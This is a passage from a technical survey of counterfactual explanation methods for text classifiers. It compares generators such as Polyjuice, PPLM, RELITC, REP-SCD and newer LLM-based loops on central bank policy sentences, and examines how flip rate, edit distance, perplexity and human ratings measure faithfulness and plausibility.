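Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with "elevated" at (2, 1), "subdued" at (−2, 1) and "banana" at (−3, 4), and the gradient was (−0.5, 0.1). Replacing "elevated" with "subdued" would give an estimated gain of 2.0, and replacing it with "banana" 2.8, so HotFlip would try "banana" first. The estimate is also rough, because it assumes the score changes linearly, and the embeddings of two words can be far apart. A generator therefore has to run the classifier on the finished sentence to check whether the label changed.

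There are too many possible edits to try them all. The median sentence in the FOMC data has 28 words. With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 840,000 ways to replace one word and about 340 billion ways to replace two. Generators therefore need a way to choose where to edit and which words to consider, and most use a language model to choose the words. CLOSS, from 2021, searches much as HotFlip does, but first uses a masked language model (one trained to fill in hidden words) to narrow the candidates to those that fit the context.

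McAleese and Keane compared five methods on a BERT classifier. Methods that swap words using gradients were good at flipping the label, while those that use a large language model to write the counterfactuals produced more natural text but often failed to flip the label.

The next four designs date from 2019 to 2023 and now serve mainly as baselines. They differ in where they use the classifier and where they get new words, and both affect what a counterfactual can reveal. The examples below rewrite the hawkish sentence "The Committee judged that strong demand would keep inflation elevated", with dovish as the target class. The sentence and its rewrites are invented, not program output, and show how each method works and tends to fail.

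### Polyjuice: rewriting without the classifier

People can write counterfactuals by hand, but each one takes four or five minutes, which gets expensive. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) automates this by fine-tuning GPT-2, a 2019 language model that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt contains the original sentence, a control code that specifies the kind of change, and a copy of the sentence with blanks for the model to fill. If the user gives only the original sentence, the model also chooses the control code and where to put the blanks.

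Polyjuice has eight codes for different kinds of change. In a sentence about a woman embracing a dog, "negation" changes the meaning so that she doesn't embrace it, and "quantifier" changes one dog to three. Other codes insert, delete, replace or rearrange words. Polyjuice learned the codes from 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, mostly from existing datasets. Because some combinations of codes and blanks produce nonsense, a filter discards any rewrite to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original. Crowd workers thought that 76% to 86% of the rewrites, depending on the dataset, were probably written by native speakers.

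Polyjuice generates rewrites without using the classifier. To explain a decision, a user generates a batch of rewrites, runs the classifier on them, and keeps the ones that change the prediction. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, questions whether this properly tests the classifier, since the classifier only filters the rewrites. If the classifier relies on an odd cue, Polyjuice will reveal it only if a rewrite happens to change that cue.

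Wu and colleagues kept the generator separate so that the same rewrites could serve several uses. They also wanted rewrites that don't change the prediction, which can reveal mistakes that a generator would miss if it stopped at the first flip. In their example, a classifier labels "It is great for kids" as positive and wrongly keeps that label when "kids" becomes "no one".

Polyjuice draws its new words from GPT-2 and from everyday sentence pairs. Even on two general tasks that compare pairs of sentences, adding randomly chosen rewrites to the training data sometimes helped no more than adding the same number of ordinary examples. Wu and colleagues suspected that Polyjuice lacked the domain knowledge to identify which changes mattered, and they got better results by placing the blanks themselves. Retraining it for a specialist field would require pairs of originals and counterfactuals, and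 *TIGTEC* (2023), which describes a rival generator, points out that such pairs don't exist for every task. The FOMC data doesn't include any.

With the negation code, Polyjuice might turn the example into "The Committee judged that strong demand would not keep inflation elevated", which is a reasonable attempt. With another code it might produce "The Committee judged that strong demand would keep ticket prices elevated", which is fluent and close to the original but changes the subject without changing the stance on policy. The central bank staff who reviewed Polyjuice's output for Dobiczek and colleagues complained mainly about irrelevant changes like this. Some actual rewrites are also ungrammatical. For example, Polyjuice produced "the information was not suggests" as a dovish version of a sentence stating that information reviewed at a meeting "suggests" that economic growth is still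 robust.

### PPLM: pushing the hidden states

A gradient step can produce a useful hidden state in a language model, even though it can't directly produce a word. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used this in PPLM, introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*, to steer the topic or tone of new text without retraining the model. PPLM wasn't designed for counterfactuals, but a later method called Generate Your Counterfactuals adapted it for them. That method has no public code, so Dobiczek and colleagues tested PPLM instead.

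The method combines two models by Bayes' rule:

$$p(x\mid a)\propto p(a\mid x)\,p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how probable GPT-2 finds the text $x$, and $p(a\mid x)$ is how strongly an attribute model associates the text with the target class $a$. The attribute model can be a list of words or a small classifier that reads GPT-2's hidden states. As GPT-2 writes, it stores a numerical record of the text so far, the history $H_t$, and uses it to predict what comes next. PPLM adds a correction $\Delta$ to that record and improves it step by step:

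$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=\Delta+\frac{\alpha\,g}{\|g\|^{\gamma}},\qquad g=\nabla_{\Delta}\log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta)$$

The gradient $g$ points towards histories that the attribute model scores as more typical of the target class. The step size is $\alpha$, and the denominator rescales the gradient. After three to ten such steps, GPT-2 predicts a distribution over the next token from the altered history, PPLM samples a token from it, and the process repeats. The gradient changes only continuous numbers, which GPT-2 turns into real words.

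Left to itself, this soon produces the textual equivalent of an adversarial example, because the attribute model can be very confident about gibberish. PPLM has two brakes. A penalty keeps the altered predictions close to those of the unaltered GPT-2, and the sampling step then mixes the two:

$$x_{t+1}\sim\frac{1}{\beta}\,\tilde p_{t+1}^{\;\gamma_{gm}}\;p_{t+1}^{\;1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

The altered distribution is $\tilde p$, the unaltered one is $p$, and $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Dathathri and colleagues found that values of $\gamma_{gm}$ between 0.8 and 0.95 work well. For example, if the next word can only be "high" or "low", GPT-2 might give "low" a probability of 0.2. If the push towards dovish text raises this to 0.7, mixing the two distributions with $\gamma_{gm}=0.9$ gives a probability of about 0.65. Mixing weakens the push only slightly for ordinary words, but much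 more for a word to which GPT-2 gives a probability close to zero.

A separate attribute model usually steers the text, rather than the classifier being explained. The attribute model works on GPT-2's hidden states, so a trained RoBERTa classifier can't simply replace it. Instead, a small model trained on the same labels steers the text, and Dobiczek and colleagues then used the classifier being explained to select among the completed texts. If the two models have learned different cues, the text will reflect those of the small model. *TIGTEC* describes a later adaptation that uses the classifier itself to steer, which would link the text more closely to the classifier.

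PPLM uses GPT-2's vocabulary but favours words that the attribute model associates with the class, so it uses more specialist terms on FOMC sentences than Polyjuice does. It has no control over edit size, because its formulas don't measure distance from the original. Dobiczek and colleagues kept the opening of a sentence and had PPLM write a new ending, up to a fixed number of tokens.

For the example sentence, the result might be "The Committee judged that weaker employment would justify further easing, and we think that the". It sounds dovish, but it becomes conversational and stops mid-sentence. In a real attempt, the text generated from the sentence about information reviewed at a meeting replaced the whole assessment of the economy with an instruction to "execute transactions in securities that are not covered by the exchange act". Even when such a text gets the target label, so much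 has changed that a reader can't tell which words led to the classifier's original label.

### RELITC: masking the words that matter

A generator can keep most of a sentence in place by first finding the words that the classifier's decision depends on. *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, RELITC, which uses feature attribution to score each word's contribution to the decision. The default attribution method is Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the inside of the classifier. In a small trial, SHAP, which needs only the outputs, gave comparable results, so RELITC could also explain a commercial model that users can only query.

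Before it can generate anything, RELITC trains a masked language model on texts from the field:

1. The attribution method scores every word in a training text.
2. RELITC masks between 20% and 55% of the words, starting with the most important.
3. It puts the label that the classifier gave the text in front, such as "hawkish:".
4. The language model, here BERT, learns to restore the missing words.

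In this way, BERT learns which words tend to fill the important positions in texts that the classifier labels hawkish or dovish. To generate a counterfactual, RELITC masks the important words in the original text but puts the *target* label in front, so BERT fills the gaps with words typical of that class.

The order of filling matters because each new word becomes context for the next. RELITC starts with the gap where BERT is most certain, as measured by entropy:

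$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

If BERT gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 for a gap, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives four words equal probability, the entropy is 2 bits, and that gap is filled after the easier ones. On restaurant and shop reviews averaging 111 words, this order produced slightly more fluent text than filling from left to right. On single sentences of about eight words, it made no real difference, so it probably helps little with a short policy sentence.

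RELITC also searches for the smallest edit that produces the target label. It first masks a quarter of the words and generates 15 candidates. If the classifier gives any of them the target label, RELITC tries again with an eighth of the words masked. If not, it masks three eighths. The search halves the remaining interval up to four times. RELITC uses the classifier to label the training texts, determine which words to mask and check the results.

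Betti and colleagues compared RELITC with MiCE, an earlier method that also masks important words but fills the gaps from left to right with a larger language model. On the long reviews, RELITC changed about half as much of the text (an edit distance of 0.12 against 0.24) but flipped 94% of labels, while MiCE flipped almost 100%. RELITC performed worst on tweets that people had labelled as sexist or non-sexist. It changed 97% of the sexist tweets enough for the classifier to label them non-sexist, but succeeded only 75% of the time in the other direction. Only 15% of the tweets were sexist, and the researchers suspect that BERT was trained on too few of them. The imbalance is milder in the FOMC data, where hawkish and dovish sentences each make up about a quarter of the total, but the training set has fewer than 2,000 sentences.

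In the example, the most important words would probably be "strong" and "elevated". Removing them gives "The Committee judged that ___ demand would keep inflation ___". BERT might predict "weak" for the first gap with high confidence. If it then chose "low" for the second, the result would be excellent. But it might choose "accommodative", which is common in dovish sentences but describes policy, not inflation. Misused specialist terms are RELITC's typical error. In the sentence about information reviewed at a meeting, it replaced "expansion in economic activity" with "impact of the response", which the new text describes as "still robust". The replacement sounds official, but it isn't clear what it refers to.

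Dobiczek and colleagues ran Polyjuice, PPLM and RELITC on the same FOMC test sentences. Each generator produced up to five rewrites per sentence, and the researchers kept the one that the classifier assigned to the target class with the most confidence. If the classifier assigned none of them to the target class, the researchers kept one at random.

| Generator | Flip rate | Average edit distance |
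|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 34% | 0.31 |
| PPLM | 51% | 0.69 |
| RELITC | 74% | 0.14 |

Closer access to the classifier may not explain the higher flip rates, because the methods also differ in other ways. Polyjuice isn't given a target class, whereas the other two use information about each class learned from labelled text. A prompted GPT-4o with no access to the classifier flipped 88% of labels on a smaller sample. Access to the classifier can help a method edit the right part of the text, but the flip rate doesn't measure that.

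### REP-SCD: words that two models accept

RELITC's BERT can put "accommodative" after "inflation" because nothing else checks its word choices. *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification* (Yang, Kenny and colleagues, 2020), published three years before RELITC, describes a stricter method. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,120 news items about possible company mergers to predict whether a deal will be completed or remain a rumour. Their generator, REP-SCD, accepts a new word only if it passes two separate tests.

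It begins by ranking the words. The importance of a word or phrase $p$ is the average drop in the classifier's raw score when $p$ disappears:

$$\phi(p)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[l(D)-l(D\setminus p)\big]$$

$D$ is a text that contains $p$, $D\setminus p$ is the same text with $p$ masked, and $l$ is the classifier's raw score. The average covers several texts because a single one can be misleading. One of the researchers' examples reports that JPMorgan is "closing in on a deal" and adds that sources are optimistic about completion. The rest of the sentence suggests the same outcome as "closing", so masking the word hardly changes the score, but this doesn't mean the word is unimportant. REP-SCD also masks negations together with the words they negate, such as "not closing" in "the deal is not closing", so that the negative message isn't attributed to "closing".

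These scores also sort the influential words into two lists, one for each class. Generation then proceeds as follows:

1. Mask the most important word in the original.
2. Let a masked language model propose words that fit the gap.
3. Keep only the proposals that also appear on the list for the opposite class.
4. Insert one of them and run the classifier.
5. If the label hasn't changed, go on to the next most important word.

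The candidates for position $i$ are $M_i\cap W_{\text{opp}}$, where $M_i$ contains the words the language model proposes and $W_{\text{opp}}$ contains the words on the opposite list. The language model filters out words that don't fit the sentence, and the list filters out words that wouldn't affect the classifier's output.

Sometimes the overlap is empty, or none of the words in it changes the label. REP-SCD then falls back on deleting the important word or inserting a word from the opposite list next to it. Yang and colleagues accept that these fallbacks make a counterfactual easier to find but less plausible. They give "John not the film" as an example of a text that might flip a sentiment label but makes no sense.

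Suppose "elevated" ranks highest in the central bank example. The language model might propose "high", "low", "stable" and "steady". If only "low" is on the dovish list, the result is "The Committee judged that strong demand would keep inflation low". If the classifier still labels this hawkish, REP-SCD moves on to "strong" and replaces it with "weak", which produces a sentence that makes economic sense. But if the first swap is enough to change the label, REP-SCD stops at a sentence that gets the economics backwards, because strong demand tends to push inflation up. Both tests check one position at a time, so neither can catch a contradiction between two words.

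This prediction is based on REP-SCD's design, because Dobiczek and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison. Like the nonsense about "balanced inflation", the contradiction could still help someone audit the classifier by showing that "low" is enough to make it label this sentence dovish despite the strong demand.

REP-SCD is more limited than the other designs. Its main operation replaces single words, so it can't introduce a phrase such as "balance of risks" in one step. It also assumes that each class has an opposite, which works for completed deals and rumours but not for a neutral sentence. With three classes, it would need a list for each and would have to use the target class's list.

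### Recent generators put the classifier in a loop

Most new generators prompt a large language model instead of using GPT-2 or BERT. The simplest approach is to ask for a minimal rewrite that changes the label. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), which introduced FIZLE, does this in one step, or in two by first asking the language model which words matter. Nothing ensures that the answer reflects how the classifier behaves, and sometimes it doesn't even match the text. In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tried the two-step version on news items with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For 64.5% of the items, the list of important words included some that weren't in the text.

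ZeroCF takes the important words from a feature attribution method, as RELITC does, and puts them in the prompt. FitCF adds worked examples. It groups the dataset into clusters of similar texts, picks texts near the centre of each, and uses ZeroCF to write counterfactuals for them. A BERT classifier checks these, and only the ones that change its prediction go into the prompt as examples. FitCF therefore does not need the human-written pairs that Polyjuice was trained on. With the largest language model tested, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the flip rate on news items rose from 21.5% with FIZLE to between 39% and 77%, depending on the attribution method. With Llama 3, the rate was already 93.5% with FIZLE and barely changed. It is hard to tell from these figures how well the counterfactuals explain a classifier, because the language model that wrote them also judged whether the label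 had changed, while the important words came from BERT.

Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, measured flips on the same BERT classifier that guided the generator. They compared two kinds of guidance. One puts the classifier's important words in the prompt. The other lets the language model write several candidates freely, runs the classifier on all of them, and keeps the one closest to the original among those that flip:

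$$x'=\arg\min_{\hat x_i:\,f(\hat x_i)=y'}d(\hat x_i,x)$$

This is the same search that Wachter and colleagues used, limited to five or ten texts that a language model has already made readable. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.1 flipped 45% of labels with an ordinary prompt and 84% when the classifier chose among ten candidates. MiCE flipped 85% but made larger edits. Supplying the important words without this check by the classifier lowered the flip rate to 40%. The language models changed most of these words, but often by deleting them or using a synonym, such as "glance" for "look". Words that support the current label may also be the wrong ones to change when the aim is a particular other label. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the language models relied on their own knowledge rather than on the classifier, so the success of the check is weak evidence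 of faithfulness.

Methods that only choose among finished candidates discard the information in failed attempts. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) instead sends a failed attempt back to the language model with feedback and asks for a revision. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of the words that most affected that prediction, or a written critique. The loop ends as soon as the classifier gives the target label, or after a set number of rounds. Stopping at the first successful flip was important because further revisions sometimes undid it.

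In tests on film reviews, news items and sentence pairs, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% on average over three other methods based on language models. One of those methods also revises its drafts, but without outside feedback. Similarity to the original fell by about 5%. Results varied considerably around these averages. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on news items, iFlip with written critiques flipped 90% of labels, compared with 64% for the best of the other methods and 42% for a plain FIZLE prompt. But its rewrites were further from the originals than FIZLE's, with a similarity of 0.53 against 0.71. A user study with only three participants and ten news items also favoured iFlip.

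Written critiques worked best overall, but they reveal little about the classifier. The language model writes them itself, using little more from the classifier than the fact that the last attempt failed. If iFlip's first draft for the central bank example were "The Committee judged that weak demand would keep inflation low" and the classifier still classified it as hawkish, that failure would be the most informative result of the run. The final text, perhaps with an added clause about cutting interest rates, would not show it. Keeping the rejected drafts would take no extra work and would give an analyst more evidence about the classifier.

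None of these newer generators was tested on specialist text in the studies that introduced them. They are better than the older designs at flipping labels in reviews, news and everyday sentences, and their vocabulary comes from the language model's general training.

| Generator | Access to the classifier | Source of vocabulary | Control over edit size | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | None while writing; filters finished texts | GPT-2 and everyday sentence pairs | Partial, through codes and blanks | A fluent but irrelevant change |
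| PPLM | Usually through a stand-in; the classifier selects finished texts | GPT-2, tilted towards the target class | None | A new, unfinished ending that loses the subject |
| RELITC | Labels training texts, locates the edit and checks the result | BERT, trained on texts from the field | Strong; searches for the smallest share of words to mask | A specialist term in the wrong place |
| REP-SCD | Ranks words, supplies the word lists and checks the result | Words that are both on the list and proposed by a language model | Strong; one word at a time until the label flips | Words that fit singly but contradict each other (expected from the design) |
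| Language models with classifier checks (2025–2026) | Supplies important words or feedback, and checks the result | A large language model's general training | Moderate; through the prompt or by choosing the closest candidate | A sensible rewrite that reflects the language model's knowledge more than the classifier's |

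## How are faithfulness and plausibility measured, and do the scores match human judgement?

Researchers usually score generated text with a few automatic measures that take seconds to calculate. Each measure detects some kinds of error and misses others. For example, the invented rewrite from the REP-SCD example, "The Committee judged that strong demand would keep inflation low", is grammatical, differs from the hawkish original by one word, and might well flip the label. But it gets the economics backwards, and none of the common scores is designed to detect that.

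### Flip rate

The flip rate measures how often a generator succeeds at its basic task of changing the label, but not why the label changed. Studies also differ in which label they check. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes counterfactuals that explain a classifier, which have to change the classifier's prediction, from those used as extra training data, which have to change the true label, the one a careful person would give.

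Automatic scores can differ a lot from human judgement, even when a capable model does the judging. In the same study, 90 native English speakers labelled counterfactuals written by five language models, and the researchers compared the flip rates from these labels with those from 15 judge models. Even the best judges were off by 22.78% on average. They mostly counted too many flips on film reviews and too few on sentence pairs. Judges fine-tuned on the task classified ordinary text most accurately, but they often matched people poorly on counterfactuals.

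A central banker may read a rewrite as hawkish even if the FOMC classifier labels it dovish. That disagreement is useful to someone auditing the classifier, but the flip rate doesn't measure it. For iFlip, Wang and colleagues use a looser flip rate that counts any change of label. Their news task has four classes, so a rewrite can count as a flip without getting the intended label.

### Three ways to measure the size of an edit

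One version of edit distance counts whole words. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) divides it by the number of words in the original:

$$d_{\text{edit}}(x,x')=\frac{\text{insertions}+\text{deletions}+\text{replacements}}{|x|}$$

The original sentence about inflation has ten words, so changing "elevated" to "low" scores 0.1. Changing "strong" to "weak" as well makes the economics sensible, but gives a worse score of 0.2. A paraphrase such as "The Committee believed that robust demand would hold inflation high" scores 0.4 and doesn't change the stance.

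Small choices in the formula also alter the results. If a generator adds ten words to a ten-word sentence, MiCE's version gives 1.0, while Kalyvas and colleagues' version, which divides by the length of the longer text, gives 0.5. Some studies count letters instead of words, so replacing "high" with "low" counts as four edits and replacing it with "subdued" counts as seven, though both replacements change a single word.

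Tree edit distance is meant to reduce this dependence on spelling. A parser turns each sentence into a tree that represents its grammatical structure, and the score is the length of the shortest sequence of node operations that turns one tree into the other:

$$d_{\text{tree}}(x,x')=\min_{s:\,T_x\to T_{x'}}|s|$$

Here $T_x$ is the tree for $x$, and $s$ is a sequence of insertions, deletions and relabellings. The score rises when a generator restructures a sentence, but a change that reverses the meaning can count as a single operation. If the nodes hold only grammatical roles, replacing "high" with "low" doesn't change the score. The score also depends on the parser, which may misparse the broken sentences that some generators produce. Without a correction for length, long sentences tend to score higher. In the comparison by Dobiczek and colleagues, tree distance ranked the three generators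 in the same order as edit distance, so it added little.

Embedding distance is supposed to measure change in meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, $e(x)$, and the score is either the straight-line distance between the two lists or the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d_{\text{emb}}=\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2\qquad \text{sim}=\frac{e(x)\cdot e(x')}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(x')\|}$$

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank the same rewrites differently. If the original is at (3, 4), a rewrite at (6, 8) has the maximum cosine similarity of 1 but is 5 away. A rewrite at (4, 3) has a lower similarity, 0.96, but is 1.4 away.

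The choice of embedding model matters more. General models often place "high" and "low" close together because the words appear in similar contexts, so a reversal of policy can look like a slight change. Dobiczek and colleagues took their embeddings from the last layer of the classifier. This makes a low distance hard to interpret, because a counterfactual that changes the classifier's decision must also change its embedding. Polyjuice had the lowest embedding distance of the three generators and also the lowest flip rate. The average distances ranged only from 20.3 to 22.0, although PPLM changed about five times as much text as RELITC.

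### Perplexity and rare words

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, usually GPT-2. Researchers use it as a stand-in for fluency, largely because human ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce, as *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) explains. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})\Big)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i\mid t_{<i})\Big)^{-1/n}$$

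where $p(t_i\mid t_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower is better. Suppose a three-word text has token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. Now replace the last word with a correct but rare technical term that has a probability of 1/64. The product falls to 1/512 and the perplexity doubles to 8, although the text may have become more precise.

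A text with three moderately unlikely words, each with a probability of 1/8, also has a perplexity of 8. The score therefore can't distinguish one surprising word in a good text from mild awkwardness throughout. *Text vectorization via transformer-based language models and n-gram perplexities* (2023) makes this point about long texts in particular.

A rare term raises perplexity less in a longer text. Making one token eight times less likely multiplies the perplexity of an $n$-token text by $8^{1/n}$, which is 2 for three tokens but only about 1.08 for 28, roughly the length of a typical FOMC sentence. At that length, making a token a thousand times less likely would raise perplexity by 28%. So one specialist term won't ruin the score of a full sentence, but several might, as might one term in a short sentence.

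In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) scored well-written Wikipedia text with GPT-2 and found further problems with perplexity. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Two sentences about Nero scored 77 and 188 separately but 61 when joined. Repeating the last ten tokens of every text, which should make the writing worse, cut the average perplexity from 412 to 36. Deleting just the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

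Perplexity scores did not match human judgement for PPLM's counterfactuals. The texts often break off mid-sentence, and lay raters found them the least fluent of the three generators' output. Yet their average perplexity was 37, compared with 101 for RELITC (lower is better). PPLM writes with GPT-2, so its text naturally has low perplexity when GPT-2 does the scoring. Dobiczek and colleagues repeated the calculation with two other models, one of them fine-tuned on financial text, and PPLM still ranked best and RELITC worst. Using a scoring model from the right field may therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

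The perplexity ratio compares each counterfactual with its own original:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{PPL}(x')}{\text{PPL}(x)}$$

Some researchers regard a ratio of 1 as ideal. (Dobiczek and colleagues describe the fraction inverted, but their numbers fit this version.) The effect of a difficult term largely cancels out if it appears in both texts, but not if the counterfactual introduces it. In the three-word example, the ratio is 2. MiCE uses a ratio of losses, which are roughly logarithms of perplexity, so the two kinds of score aren't interchangeable. With the same token probabilities, the ratio of losses would be $\log 8/\log 4=1.5$.

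### Calling different things plausible

McAleese and Keane report median perplexity under the name "plausibility", although it measures something closer to fluency. Dobiczek and colleagues use the average distance from real sentences of the target class, a measure of statistical plausibility. *Output Similarity*, an entry in a catalogue of evaluation methods by the German AI research centre DFKI, describes a third test, which a counterfactual passes if the classifier's output for it nearly matches the output for at least one real example of the target class. An adversarial example could pass, since it only has to produce the right output.

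The questions put to human raters vary just as much. Dobiczek and colleagues trace the usual fluency question, whether a text "reads like good English", to 1994 work on machine translation, where raters were supposed to ignore whether the meaning was correct. They also quote two earlier questions about plausibility. Yang and colleagues asked about plausibility "mainly in terms of grammar and comprehension", and Gilo and Markovitch (2024), who rewrote film reviews, asked whether the result was still a film review.

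The sentence in which strong demand keeps inflation low would do well on all of these questions, because it is good English, easy to follow and sounds like a central bank. Dobiczek and colleagues also require a plausible counterfactual to resemble real data, match the target class, and make changes that suit the field in meaning and context. Only the last requirement gives a rater a clear reason to mark the sentence down. The same sentence could therefore score 4 out of 5 on Yang and colleagues' question and 2 on Dobiczek and colleagues' definition.

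Even the stricter definition combines several judgements in one number. A 3 means the text has several mistakes but reflects the right sentiment, and a 1 means the changes are nonsensical. A sensible, well-written sentence with the wrong stance has no obvious place on that scale. Plausibility also overlaps with fluency, whose definition includes the common use of terms, so an expert could deduct points for a misused term under fluency, plausibility or both. The fluency definition also covers capital letters and unfinished sentences, so output may lose points for being in lower case, which one line of code could fix.

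In other studies, people rate the explanation as a whole instead of the text. iFlip's raters judged whether a counterfactual sufficiently explained the model's decision, whether it showed how to reach a different outcome, and whether the change was practical. The first is hard to judge without knowing how the model works. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses 206 people's ratings of 30 scenarios on eight qualities, including trust, fairness and complexity. Complexity is rated from −2 to 2 and the other qualities from 1 to 6, so even within this dataset the scores need converting before they can be compared.

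Language models are cheaper raters than people, but the evidence for using them is mixed. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) finds that three judge models' ratings of counterfactuals correlated weakly or negatively with people's ratings. Two of the judges' ratings were essentially uncorrelated with each other. Models and people agreed fairly well in the iFlip user study, but it was very small.

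### Do the scores predict what people think?

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. They trained classifiers on three public tabular datasets, covering mushroom toxicity, obesity levels and heart disease. They produced counterfactuals with a single generator and chose 85 with a wide range of metric scores. Each of 167 lay participants saw 12 of these as tables with the changes highlighted. Participants rated whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings were closely related, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

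They compared these ratings with seven automatic metrics:

- **Sparsity** is the number of features that changed.
- **Proximity** is the distance from the original.
- **Closeness** is the distance from the nearest training examples.
- **Diversity** measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- **The oracle score** multiplies the probabilities that two separate classifiers give to the target class.
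- **The trust score** divides the distance to the nearest examples of any other class by the distance to the nearest examples of the predicted class. If these distances are 3 and 2, it is 1.5.
- **Completeness** measures how much of the importance of the model's five most influential features belongs to features that changed.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with ratings of overall quality ($r=0.307$), accounting for about 9% of their variation. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. Completeness is the closest of the seven scores to a measure of faithfulness, since it depends on which features the model uses. We would expect its lack of correlation from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, because the participants could not see what the model relied on.

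The correlations between metrics and ratings differed by dataset. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. In the obesity dataset, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with ratings, between 0.37 and 0.52. In the heart disease dataset, no correlations were significant.

The signs of the correlations are hard to interpret because participants rated from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so low numbers were good. Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing the scale, yet they read the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. That reading is correct only if high numbers are good. If they didn't reverse the scale, people preferred more changes and gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores. The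 published averages suggest an unreversed scale. Understandability has the lowest average of the five questions, 1.87. On a reversed scale it would be the worst-rated quality, which would be surprising for a short table with highlighted changes. But the researchers may have reversed the numbers only for the correlations. Either way, the strength of each correlation is the same, and the results for mushrooms and obesity still disagree.

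Combining metrics didn't reliably improve predictions of human ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of metrics with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each model on counterfactuals left out of its training data. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating. The best kind of model, a random forest, averaged −0.47. In one of the more favourable cases, predicting satisfaction for heart disease, the best combination of three metrics reached 0.33, and adding more than three or four made the predictions worse. Since that 0.33 is the best of many attempts on 25 counterfactuals, it is probably partly due to luck.

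With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so weaker ones may exist. It also included no experts and no text. The researchers deliberately avoided data that require specialist knowledge, and anyone can easily understand mushroom features such as a fishy odour. The results are good evidence against using these metrics as a substitute for lay opinion, but they don't show whether ratings by doctors or central bankers would follow the metrics more closely. The next section covers central bankers' ratings.

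### Comparing machines with what people would write or draw

Kalyvas and colleagues instead measured the share of a language model's edits that fell on words human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, this score rose and the edits became smaller, but the flip rate fell. Edits that look more human can therefore change the model's decision less often. The score also assumes that the model uses the same evidence as people. If it relies on a cue that annotators didn't mark, changing that cue is the right edit but doesn't count towards the score.

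In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) had people make complete counterfactuals. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, along with the network's label and the correct one. The students used a drawing tool to change each image so that the network would classify it correctly, and half of them were told to make the smallest possible changes. Five more students did a similar task with 30 quick sketches of objects such as bicycles and pizzas. The researchers then compared the drawings with the output of four generators, including REVISE and the search method of Wachter and colleagues.

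People made much larger edits than three of the four generators, and only REVISE changed the digits about as much or more. Students told to edit as little as possible made smaller changes than the others, but still larger ones than those three generators. For a helicopter that the network mistook for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while REVISE found no answer and the other generators altered a few scattered pixels. People's drawings were also closer to typical examples of the correct class by the network's internal measure of similarity. The network's average confidence in the correct label was 0.94 for people's digits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the generators'.

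Delaney and colleagues averaged the students' drawings of each image before comparing them. Averaging can't explain the large edits, because an averaged drawing is never further from the original than the individual drawings are on average. It might partly explain why the edits look typical, since it smooths out individual quirks. People also did worse than REVISE on one measure of realism, which compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the data. For digits, people scored 0.06 and REVISE scored 0.32, where higher is better.

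The drawings are a standard for plausibility only, because the students knew the right answer and tried to draw a clear example of it without knowing what had misled the network. It is also unclear how far the result extends to text, because a single altered word can be as meaningful as a set of rotor blades, while a few altered pixels are invisible. A central banker might well change only "elevated" and "strong", a small edit by any of the text scores but still a sensible one.

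### A minimal set of measurements for a specialist field

No single score measures both faithfulness to the classifier and plausibility in the field, so a study needs separate measurements of each. The following measurements are feasible with a few hundred sentences and a handful of experts.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate towards the target class, with failed attempts kept | How often the generator gets the intended label from the classifier | Why the label changed |
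| Word edit distance, with the edits marked | How much of the original the generator changed | Whether the changes make sense |
| Undoing each edit and running the classifier again | Which edits the new label depends on | What the classifier does with other sentences |
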